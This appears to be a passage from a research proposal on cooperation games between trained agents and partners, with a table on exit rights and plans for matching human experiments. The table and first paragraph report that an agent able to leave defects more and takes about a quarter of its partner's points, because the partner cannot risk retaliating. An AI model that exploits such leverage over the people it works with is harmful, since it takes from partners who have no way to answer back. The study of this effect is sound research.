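| Who can leave | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Average cooperation | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85% | 85% | 85% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Both | 85% | 85% | 85% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
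| Only the agent | 70% | 100% | 85% | 3.60 | 2.10 |

Average cooperation is 85% in every group, and the pair's total points barely change. But when only the agent can leave, its partner loses about a quarter of its points. The partner cooperates more because it can't risk retaliating, and this offsets the agent's extra defections in the average. The points are calculated assuming that neither side's move depends on the other's in the same round.

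### Running the same test with people

People could play the same game as the agents, with the same payoffs and randomly assigned rights to leave. But people can't practise for thousands of episodes, and they start out more cooperative than untrained learners. It is therefore more useful to compare how much each group's behaviour changes when only one side can leave than to compare how much each group cooperates overall.

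The experimenters could also study why people hold back. They could ask people before each choice what they expect from their partner, much as Jiang and colleagues asked selectors, to show whether they feared retaliation. In another version, people could play against a program whose points went to nobody. If they took more from the program than from a person who behaved the same way, concern for the other person was probably part of why they held back.

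People could then choose whether to continue with a trained agent. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) used such choices to measure which agents people preferred. It notes that when partner choices have real stakes, participants are less likely to do what they think the experimenters want. It also argues that people may strongly prefer one of two agents even when both bring similar benefits. An agent's effect on its partner's points may therefore not predict whether a partner who is free to leave would stay.
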